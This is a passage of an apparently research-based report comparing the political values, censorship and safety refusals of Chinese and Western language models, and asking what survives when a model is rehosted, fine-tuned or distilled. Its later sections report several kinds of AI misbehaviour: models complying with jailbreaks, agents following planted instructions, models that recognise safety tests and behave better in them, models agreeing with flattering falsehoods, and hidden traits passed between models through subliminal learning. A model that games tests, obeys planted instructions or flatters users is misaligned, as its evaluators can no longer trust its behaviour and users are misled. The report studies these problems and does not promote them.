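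In English, all four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky positively overall, and Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin negatively. The Western models also rated Xi Jinping negatively, while DeepSeek rated him favourably on the economy and international relations but slightly below neutral on human rights.

The appendix *Statistical Tests for Figures* (Chang et al., 2025) gives the difference in ratings between every pair of models on each of the four policy areas. The next table shows the average size of these differences, regardless of which model gave the higher rating.

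| Leader | Average gap between DeepSeek and a Western model, in points | Average gap between two Western models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Xi | 1.28 | 0.56 |
| Putin | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Macron | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Trump | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Zelensky | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Biden | 0.26 | 0.29 |

DeepSeek's ratings differ clearly from the Western models' only for Xi Jinping. It rated him between 1.0 and 1.8 points higher than the Western models in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the twelfth, GPT-4o's rating was almost the same as DeepSeek's and 1.63 points above Grok's. For the other five leaders, the average gap was 0.44 points between DeepSeek and a Western model and 0.34 between two Western models.

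The article says that DeepSeek consistently rated Putin higher than the Western models did, but according to the appendix, GPT-4o rated him higher than DeepSeek did in two of the four policy areas. DeepSeek also rated Zelensky at least as high as GPT-4o did in all four, so it doesn't simply favour China's partners over America's.

A company's nationality or owner also does not reliably predict the other ratings. Mistral's model rated the French president lower than DeepSeek did in every policy area. Grok rated Trump lower than DeepSeek and GPT-4o did, and was very favourable to Zelensky while Elon Musk was publicly criticising him.

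Nearly all these differences are statistically significant, but that means little when a model is asked the same question thousands of times. With that many answers, even a difference of 0.03 points is significant, and people may not notice a difference that small in a conversation.

Language made a large difference to two of DeepSeek's ratings. DeepSeek rated Xi 1.51 points higher in Simplified Chinese than in English, and Biden 0.99 points lower. GPT-4o rated both men lower in Simplified Chinese, Xi by 0.18 points and Biden by 0.28. DeepSeek's own training or filters probably contributed, because if Chinese text were simply more favourable to Xi, GPT-4o's rating of him should have risen too. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, which censored heavily in Chinese but relatively lightly in English, Spanish and Arabic. The article says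 DeepSeek also rated China higher in Chinese, but the appendix gives that difference as 0.00, so this result is unreliable.

### Placing a model on a map of human values

Other researchers compare models with the public in different countries. The best-known tool for this is the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which turns answers to ten survey questions into a position on two axes. The first axis runs from traditional to secular values. Its questions cover God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and what children should learn. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values. Its questions cover happiness, trust in other people, petitions, homosexuality and political priorities.

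Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put these questions to 12 models. They first took the average answers from 88 countries and rescaled them so that all ten questions had the same spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the two weighted sums of the ten answers that captured the most variation between countries. These sums are a country's coordinates on the map. They placed each model on the map by applying the same calculation to its answers. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses a simpler version that gives equal weight to every component of an axis.

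Ten of the 12 models answered enough questions to be placed on the map. All ten, including four Chinese models, were in the self-expression half, where English-speaking and Protestant European countries lie. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was at (3.38, −0.60), not far from GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18).

The exact positions are much less reliable. The researchers told each model to answer as a human being and varied whether the instructions were neutral, friendly or combative. These variations alone moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Llama 3.1 refused under all 30 wordings to say whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable, so it had no position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question about homosexuality, but its answer changed in 25 of the 29 alternative wordings.

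Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's answers when they repeated the question, plus the standard deviation when they reworded the instructions. The signal is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. For example, if a model's answers vary by 0.5 when repeated and by 1.0 when reworded, and the models' averages vary by 1.2, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2 = 1.25. In 49 of 117 cases, the ratio was above 1, which means that the noise exceeded the differences between models.

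A high ratio can mean that a model is erratic or that the models agree with each other. In either case, the survey can't reliably distinguish that model from the others.

Forced-choice questionnaires can also mislead because researchers usually tell the model to reply with only a number, and few people use a chatbot that way. A model that picks 9 out of 10 for whether abortion is justifiable might set out both sides evenly if a user asked about it in conversation. The number shows the model's most likely answer when it must choose one, but it is weak evidence of how the model would otherwise handle the subject.

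### Whether Chinese models answer like Chinese people

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison, covering ten Chinese and ten American models. The models responded to 36 statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about things such as harm, equality, loyalty and authority. They also answered 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. The study compared their answers with those of about 1,000 people for the first survey and 5,000 for the second, roughly half of them Chinese and half American.

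Their measure of similarity works like a correlation. A score of 1 means a person and a model rank and space their answers the same way, and 0 means their answers are unrelated. If a person answers 5, 3 and 1 to three questions and a model answers 4, 3 and 2, the score is 1, because they have the same priorities even though the model's answers are less extreme.

All 20 models resembled Americans more than Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment, than the Chinese participants were. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

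Part of the models' apparent American lean on the moral questionnaire comes from how much the Chinese participants differed from each other. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The World Values Survey questions also leave out politics, partly because there were no Chinese answers to questions about security and political systems. The study therefore couldn't detect whether a Chinese model that shared American attitudes to divorce still favoured one-party rule.

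Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion using a survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores countries on six dimensions, including acceptance of unequal power, individualism and long-term thinking. The researchers added up each model's distance from a country on all six. DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States, and GPT-5 was 76.75. Both DeepSeek models they tested stayed closer to the United States than to China, even when the researchers questioned them in Chinese and told them to answer as a Chinese person.

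However, Hofstede's formulas make these distances sensitive to small changes in the answers. The score for acceptance of unequal power, for instance, multiplies the average answer to some questions by 35, so a shift of half a point on one of them moves the score by 17.5. Luther and Brown call a model strongly aligned with a country if their scores differ by an average of 15 points or less per dimension. They also asked models what "the average person" feels, which tests the models' beliefs about people as much as their own values.

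*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the values of the country where their developers work. The researchers asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debate website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Each statement was scored by how agreement with it relates to Hofstede's dimensions.

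But the comparison behind this conclusion includes only statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, which makes any difference look larger. When Negru and colleagues used every relevant statement, the models no longer divided neatly by country. When each model answered in its developer's main language, DeepSeek was closer to the American model Llama than to Qwen on five of the six dimensions. Qwen fit Chinese survey results well, but the study is better evidence that Chinese companies' models differ from each other than that they share a Chinese outlook.

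Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why Chinese models give such American answers. Haslett and colleagues point to the large share of English in web text, training methods that reward harmlessness, and the possibility that Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which wants Washington to act against this last practice, asserts that much of the apparent progress of Chinese AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, the extraction may have transferred American values too.

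### Country, language, company and generation

The developer's country explains less than the language of the question. Haslett and colleagues measured how much more a model resembled people from a country when each of three things matched that country:

| What matched | Increase in similarity, moral questionnaire | Increase in similarity, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the survey | 0.017 | 0.042 |
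| Nationality the researchers told the model to adopt | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Developer's country | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Language mattered four or five times as much as the developer's country, but neither came close to cancelling the overall lean toward American answers. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) also found that models' moral judgements in Chinese were unexpectedly close to those in Danish, although China's and Denmark's institutions differed more than those of any other pair of countries in the study.

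The language a model reasons in may matter more than the language of the question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gave 13 models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and separately set the language they explained their judgements in. The language of the explanation accounted for roughly twice as much of the variation in judgements as the language of the dilemma. A German user of DeepSeek could therefore get different moral advice depending on whether the model reasons in Chinese or English before answering in German, though the study tested only English and Chinese.

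Differences between models from the same company can be larger than differences between countries. In Luther and Brown's English test, GPT-4 was 191.75 points from the United States and 127.75 from China. The newer GPT-5 was 76.75 from the United States, 115 points closer than GPT-4, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 differed by 8 points on that distance. On Nguyen and Ahmad's cultural map, GPT-4o was about 3.0 units from GPT-4o-mini but only 0.8 from Qwen2.5-7B. Some of this is noise, but if there were a strong national pattern, models from the same country should still have been closer together.

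No study has compared country, language, company and model generation in a single analysis. Researchers would need to ask several generations of models from each of many companies the same questions in the same languages.

### The political slant of Western models

Western models have political leanings of their own, so they are not a neutral standard for judging Chinese ones. Haslett and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 that found language models align with liberal values. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier research in which models' opinions were closest to those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. The answers about homosexuality and corporal punishment fit this description, as do the high ratings for Biden and low ones for Trump.

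The public in most countries Pew surveys has little confidence in Trump, so a low rating for him isn't necessarily a sign of partisan bias. But an American conservative would have some reason to think the leading chatbots don't share their values. The slant is also stronger in some companies' models than in others. Negru and colleagues describe Meta's Llama as somewhat further left than GPT.

Anti-establishment users who switch to a Chinese model therefore get much the same slant as they would from a Western one. A supporter of Alternative for Germany who leaves ChatGPT because it seems too liberal will probably find that DeepSeek gives similar answers about homosexuality and rates Trump only slightly higher than ChatGPT does. Grok, despite its reputation, rated Trump lower than either of them in March 2025. Newer versions may differ, especially because American companies have faced political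 pressure to change their models.

### US government pressure on models' values

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should put accuracy and objectivity first and admit when the evidence is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

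In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and descriptions of their models. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

The American order is much weaker than China's regulation, which applies to every chatbot offered to the public there. An American company can ignore the order if it doesn't sell to the federal government, and it can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. But companies that do sell to the government may, like Chinese companies, change their model for everyone rather than build a separate version. The order also lets officials decide what counts as neutral, so an administration could use it to favour its own views.

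Washington's dispute with Anthropic was about what the government could do with Claude, not about the model's political opinions.

It is unclear whether the order has changed any model's values. Chang and colleagues collected their ratings four months before the order. Of the 12 models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was released after it, and that model was still in the self-expression half of the map. One model is too few to judge by, especially without a measurement of its predecessor. A better test would ask the same questions of successive versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok from before and after July 2025, and of Chinese models from the same months. If only the American models' values changed, the order would be a plausible cause.

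### Refusing dangerous requests

Developers also decide which harmful requests a model should refuse. Government institutes have tested refusals more carefully than moral attitudes, but they have run few such tests on Chinese models. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

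In 2025, NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8%. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing.

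The results for a newer Chinese model are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the following:

- **Cyberattacks.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks.
- **Biology.** It answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models.
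- **Planted instructions.** None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded in hijacking it. It also resisted attacks designed specifically for it better than other open-weight models, though not as well as the closed American ones.

The biology comparison isn't quite like for like. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filter that Z.ai may use. It tested the American models with all the safeguards the public encounters, including separate software that blocks dangerous requests. The results therefore compare GLM's weights with hosted American services, and can't show how much of the difference comes from the models' training or whether an American open-weight model would do any better than GLM.

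The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. The assessment can't be used to compare its refusals with those of American models, because the evaluators switched off the American models' additional safeguards to measure their capabilities.

Chinese companies publish few results from their safety testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research company SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases from nine companies and found safety results for 31. Only nine of those 31 had results at or before launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and it is hard to say how unusual this publication rate is without the same count for American companies.

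Tests may also become less informative for models from both countries, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models in recognising them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

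Neither of the 2026 government assessments measured how readily models agree with their users, which may matter more to most people than help with cyberattacks. The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Chang and colleagues, who told DeepSeek and GPT-4o to adopt a certain opinion of a leader, then asked whether they agreed with false claims about that leader. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Putin had knelt before Xi. Because the models were following an instruction to play a role rather than giving in to a user, the experiment can't show which country's models flatter people more.

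### Which differences are large, small or unsettled

| Difference | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of Xi Jinping | Large | DeepSeek rated him 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than Western models in 11 of 12 comparisons |
| Opinions of other leaders | Small in English | DeepSeek differed from Western models only slightly more than they differed from each other |
| Attitudes to sex, family and punishment | Small | All 20 models tested by Haslett and colleagues were closer to Americans than to Chinese people |
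| Broader cultural values | Unsettled, probably small | Luther and Brown found DeepSeek close to the United States, while Negru and colleagues found national differences in a selected set of statements |
| Left–right slant | Unsettled, probably small | Models from both countries tend to give liberal answers, but few studies compare them directly on domestic politics |
| Effect of the US order on "woke AI" | Unsettled | No before-and-after comparison |
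| Answering sensitive biology questions | Large in 2026 tests, cause unsettled | GLM-5.2 answered more than American models, which had extra filters |
| Refusing openly malicious requests | Large in 2025, unsettled since | DeepSeek complied with 94% under a jailbreak, but GLM-5.2 refused most requests in a different test |
| Agreeing with the user | Unsettled | CAISI's 2026 assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 didn't measure it |

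## What remains after a model is downloaded, retrained or distilled

Many people use a Chinese model that another company runs or has changed. The third link is that the model's dispositions are still present in the version these people use.

There are four main routes from the developer to the user, and the evidence suggests that Chinese censorship fares differently on each:

| Route | The developer's filter | Trained-in refusals and stock answers | Gaps due to censored training text |
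|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Stays | Stay | Stay |
| The same weights on another company's servers | Usually goes | Stay | Stay |
| A derivative trained further for a task | Goes | Probably stay, unless the new training covers the same subjects | Stay, unless new text fills them |
| A different model distilled from the first | Goes | Mostly go, unless the training examples contain them | Depend mainly on the second model's own pretraining |

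The route probably matters less for broader values than for censorship. Chinese and Western models give similar answers about family, sex and punishment, so a derivative that keeps Qwen's attitudes should differ little from a distilled model that keeps Llama's. The tests of these routes measured censorship but not these attitudes.

### How many derivatives are built on Chinese models

Lambert and Brand found that 70% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Qwen alone accounted for 69%. Meta's share fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11%, and the European share from 58% in January 2024 to 4%. *Two Loops* (Luong, March 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on the site.

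February may have been unusual because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand say Qwen's share has been at least 40% since May 2025 and is slowly growing. They count derivatives that have more than five downloads and whose pages name the base model, so many of these models may have hardly any users.

Public counts also omit derivatives that companies do not release. The American company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as the base for its Composer 2 coding model, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. One such product can have more users than thousands of hobbyists' models combined.

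### The same model with and without a filter

The clearest comparison comes from a non-political test. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked 20 models about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions for Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but Kimi answered all 20 when Spörer sent the same requests through an intermediary called NanoGPT.

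Eight of the refused questions concerned the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions that protests in Hong Kong disrupted its business. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Since Kimi could answer every question, a filter must have caused the refusals. According to Spörer, NanoGPT passed the requests to Moonshot's own servers, so changing the route can remove a filter even when Moonshot still hosts the model.

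Few business users would notice either way. Spörer's final data contain 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts to answer by the eight Chinese models tested (0.08%). Adding the 20 refusals from Moonshot's interface raises the rate to 0.16%. Fifteen of the 18 came from three DeepSeek models that each refused the same five questions about Moutai.

Intermediaries can also block requests. Cyril Gorlla, founder of the American AI company CTGT, writes in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that OpenRouter blocked some of the company's test questions, so CTGT had to run the models on its own machines to get answers.

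### What R1 censors without a filter

A model keeps what training put into its weights wherever it runs. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed this for DeepSeek R1 in *R1dacted*. They gathered questions on subjects that China censors, some from Reddit and Twitter and others written by GPT-4o. They discarded any that American models flagged as unsafe and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

This set contains only questions that R1 censors, so it can't show how often R1 censors sensitive questions in general. For a better measure, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86.

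In the larger set, 97% of the censored answers were stock statements favourable to China and 3% were refusals. R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out first in both kinds of answer. People who download R1 to avoid the app's vanishing answers will therefore still encounter censorship, mostly as stock statements.

Other models of the period censored much less without their filters. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the researchers ran it themselves, though Alibaba's website censored the same model much more heavily. DeepSeek's V3, running on Microsoft's cloud, censored 13% of the questions. The comparison favors these models because the researchers chose the questions based on how R1 reacted to them. The QwQ figure also counts only clear refusals, so it would miss an answer that repeats Beijing's account.

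These results are from early 2025, and SpeechMap's tests of downloadable Qwen3 models suggest that newer models may be stricter. Liu and colleagues also found that open-weight models were more likely to refuse political requests about China than the same requests about other places.

Censorship also depends on the task. Naseh and colleagues saw none when they asked R1 to summarise and translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. A company that uses R1's weights to summarise documents may therefore never encounter censorship, whereas a filter like Moonshot's can block a request because of one sentence in the document.

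R1 also censored less in some languages. It censored 99.6% of the 10,030 questions in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. NIST found a larger difference in Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. If Kimi's answers in other European languages are similar to those in Spanish, many of its European users would get less of Beijing's account than the tests in Chinese suggest.

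### Perplexity's retrained R1

Perplexity made *R1 1776*, an uncensored version of R1, by identifying about 300 censored topics and training the model on 40,000 prompts about them, according to Naseh and colleagues. The company then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and people and language models judged whether the answers were evasive.

Perplexity wrote its own test and had an interest in the result, but independent evidence supports it. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 all 10,030 of their questions, and it gave no refusals or stock answers.

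Its answers were not always accurate, though. The researchers compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions with the answers R1 gave once they had bypassed its censorship. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the original R1 more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. For example, R1 1776 wrote that the dissident Qin Yongmin was a student leader in the 1989 protests and co-wrote Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false.

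Naseh and colleagues compared Perplexity's approach with their own and used language models to judge the results, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, R1 must have contained a good deal of information about these subjects all along, which alignment had trained it to withhold. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) likewise concludes that R1's censorship is neither a detachable layer nor a permanent part of the model.

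Censorship may be harder to remove from Qwen. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) suppressed the political censorship in four models and asked them 32 questions. Three of the models, including a DeepSeek and a GLM model, then gave accurate answers. In the Qwen model, the censorship was entangled with factual knowledge, and suppressing it did not reliably produce accurate answers. Perplexity's success with R1 is therefore weak evidence that the same can be done with Qwen, which far more developers build on.

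### Further training for an ordinary task

Most companies that make derivative models want them to read contracts or answer questions about orders, and have no interest in censorship. They train the models on examples of that work. If no example mentions Xinjiang, nothing in the training pushes a model to answer differently about it.

Trained-in censorship should therefore mostly survive ordinary business training, though such training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Direct evidence is lacking. Researchers have tested derivatives made to remove censorship and distilled models, but testing the effect of ordinary business training would require asking a Qwen model the same sensitive questions before and after it.

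The version a company starts from probably matters too. Developers often publish a base version, which has only been pretrained, and an instruct version, which they have also aligned to hold conversations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the two for Qwen2.5. The researchers trained the base version to reproduce the instruct version's internal activity on harmless text, then checked how closely the two matched on other subjects. The mismatch was largest on subjects politically sensitive in China. These subjects did not stand out when the researchers repeated the test with Meta's Llama 2.

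This suggests that Alibaba introduced Qwen2.5's special treatment of Chinese politics during alignment. A derivative of the base version should therefore inherit less of it, though it would still have any gaps left by censored training text. But the experiment measured differences in the models' internal activity, which don't show how much their answers differ. A small company would usually choose the instruct version anyway, because it can already hold a conversation.

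### Models distilled from a censored one

DeepSeek used about 800,000 training examples to distil R1 into six smaller models, four based on Qwen and two on Llama. Figures from Naseh and colleagues show that hardly any of R1's censorship transferred to these models, although Ko cites their work for the claim that it does transfer. Each model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions, or about 15 to 30, mostly about Tiananmen Square. Answers that merely left out awkward facts wouldn't count as censored, so some soft censorship could have gone unnoticed.

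Distillation can pass on censorship, however, if the training examples contain it. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan. It gave censored answers to 82% of them when the training data included ten of R1's answers, and to 95.5% when it included 30, less than 3% of the data.

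The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, while the model's scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. A developer who checked only those scores wouldn't notice the censorship. DeepSeek's own distilled models probably censored so little because few of the 800,000 training examples were about Chinese politics.

In 2026, CTGT tested a more typical commercial case by using DeepSeek V4 Flash to train versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, on financial problems. To check for censorship, it wrote 152 pairs of questions, matching each question about China with one about a similar subject elsewhere. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human ratings (r = 0.948).

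On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by 45 points. Every distilled model's gap was within one point of that of the GPT-OSS model it started from. In an example from Albergotti, DeepSeek responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a distilled model described "internment-type facilities".

The result is unsurprising because the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. CTGT also sells distilled models, though it says those don't use Chinese models. But the experiment addresses a worry among financial companies that a model could pick up censorship from a Chinese teacher model even when all the training examples are about option prices.

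### Hidden transfer through unrelated data

That worry comes from research on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original discovery. A "teacher" model that prefers a particular animal generates sequences of numbers. Researchers remove anything that refers to the animal and train a "student" model on the rest, and the student sometimes develops the same preference.

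The preference may pass from teacher to student because both began with the same weights. Training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs then tends to move its weights in the same direction that the teacher's moved. This movement can include the changes responsible for the preference. If the two began with different weights, the same training needn't have that effect.

Three studies from 2026 tried this with Qwen models: *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, *Beyond Owls* and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

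| Source | Teacher | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Qwen2.5-7B | The same model | Named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 | Named the cat in a few percent of answers, up from none |
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo, an American model | No transfer, nor in the other direction |
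| *Beyond Owls* | Qwen3.6-35B | The same model | Became better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers |
| *Beyond Owls* | Qwen3.6-35B | Nemotron, from Nvidia | 9.5% accuracy at counting letters, compared with 9.3% for a control |

Tang and colleagues ran many more combinations with much smaller models. When teacher and student were the same model, the student showed a stronger preference than every control in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. With two different architectures, this happened in 14% of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is far weaker.

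Transfer can also be fragile when the teacher and student share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and put an instruction identifying the model as Qwen before each example. After training, the student named wolves 50% of the time with that instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a different model, so this limit may not be general.

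For most companies, hidden transfer probably adds little to the risk of censorship. A Qwen derivative trained on Qwen's outputs already has Qwen's dispositions. A Mistral model trained on those same outputs has a different base, so it should pick up at most a weak trace of those dispositions.

It is riskier for a company to remove the censorship from a Qwen model and then train it on text from the original Qwen. The censorship could conceivably return even if the text is all about parcel deliveries. The Qwen experiments above involved animals and letter counting, so they don't show whether political censorship would transfer this way. CTGT says it plans to test a Chinese teacher model with a Qwen student model next.

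### A start-up that builds on Qwen

Suppose a German start-up makes a chat assistant for online clothing shops. It downloads the instruct version of a Qwen3 model, trains it on 20,000 past conversations about sizes, deliveries and refunds, and runs it on a server in Frankfurt. Alibaba's filter is gone, and no customer data go to China. But none of the conversations are about Chinese politics, so whatever Qwen learned about it is probably still in the model.

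Customers could meet some of the model's dispositions:

- **Agreeing with the customer.** This could affect any conversation, for instance if the assistant accepts a false claim about the refund policy. But the start-up's training would probably change this habit more than any other, and there is no good evidence that Qwen is worse than Western models in this respect.
- **Taiwan.** A customer who asks about delivery to Taiwan might read that it is part of China, which is what the hosted Qwen3 Max told Ko.
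- **Xinjiang.** Someone who asks whether the cotton in a shirt was produced with forced labour could get an answer that leaves out or denies the evidence. This is the most serious case, because the customer may decide what to buy on the strength of it.
- **Chinese culture.** A question about a traditional design could bring up a political slogan. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an article from a Central European think tank, mentions a study that found Communist Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. Qwen may behave differently.

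They would probably never trigger others:

- **Chinese history and leaders.** Hardly anyone asks a clothing shop about Tiananmen Square or Xi Jinping, except to test the chatbot.
- **Political organising.** The model might refuse to help with a petition in Suzhou, but customers have no reason to ask for one.
- **European security.** CEPA, an American think tank, reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek concealing key information about Estonian security. If Qwen does the same, it won't come up in a conversation about a jacket.
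- **Filter errors.** The Ralph Lauren refusals in Spörer's test came from filters on Chinese companies' own services, which the start-up doesn't use.

If the assistant answers 100,000 questions a month and one in 5,000 concerns Taiwan or Xinjiang, it will answer 20 such questions. If half of those answers follow Beijing's account, ten customers a month will read one. The start-up could check for this by asking the finished model a few dozen such questions in German, and could pass questions about cotton to its staff.

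A company could also use Qwen only to write sample conversations, then train a Mistral model on them. Its customers would then probably not encounter any of Qwen's political leanings, as long as someone checked the samples for answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang.

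## Whether a model's values change what users believe

The fourth link requires that users encounter a model's dispositions in their own conversations and that the answers change what they believe or do. There is good evidence on both, but most of it concerns American models.

### How much chatbot use concerns politics

Politics makes up a small share of what people ask chatbots. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used two language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from three public collections dating from 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.3% of the conversations in WildChat, which come from public ChatGPT services, and in 3.9% of those in LMSYS-Chat, from a website where people compare models. The figure was 18.7% for conversations that users had shared by public link, but people probably share political conversations more readily than other kinds.

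Zu defines politics broadly enough to include questions about how a state benefit works. Policy and government services each made up almost 19% of WildChat's political conversations, and elections made up less than 5%.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* gives a much lower figure for politics, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, although the share rose by about a fifth in states that held primary elections in May. Anthropic counts geopolitics and taxes as separate topics, which explains part of the gap, and many people use Claude for work.

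Surveys give higher figures because they count people instead of conversations. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8%, or about one in six chatbot users, were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections in October.

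The British figure is higher, but it comes from a question that covered more than the election. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots to look up current affairs or political issues before the 2024 general election.

People in some of DeepSeek's stronger markets ask AI about politics more often. In WildChat, politics made up 5.8% of use in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.3% in North America. The share was also higher in authoritarian countries (4.0%) than in democracies (3.1%). Zu suggests that people may turn to AI where other political information is scarce, censored or distrusted. Another possible explanation is that where few people use AI, those who do are unusually interested in politics.

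### How often a user might meet a censored answer

These figures allow a rough estimate of exposure. According to OpenAI data that Zu cites, about 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. The next table is based on the assumptions that users of Chinese models send as many messages and that each conversation on a sensitive subject contains one relevant answer.

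| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per conversation | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Conversations per user per year | 170 | 340 | 680 |
| Share of conversations about politics | 0.5% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Share of political conversations on a subject sensitive in China | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Share of those with a censored answer | 20% | 50% | 80% |
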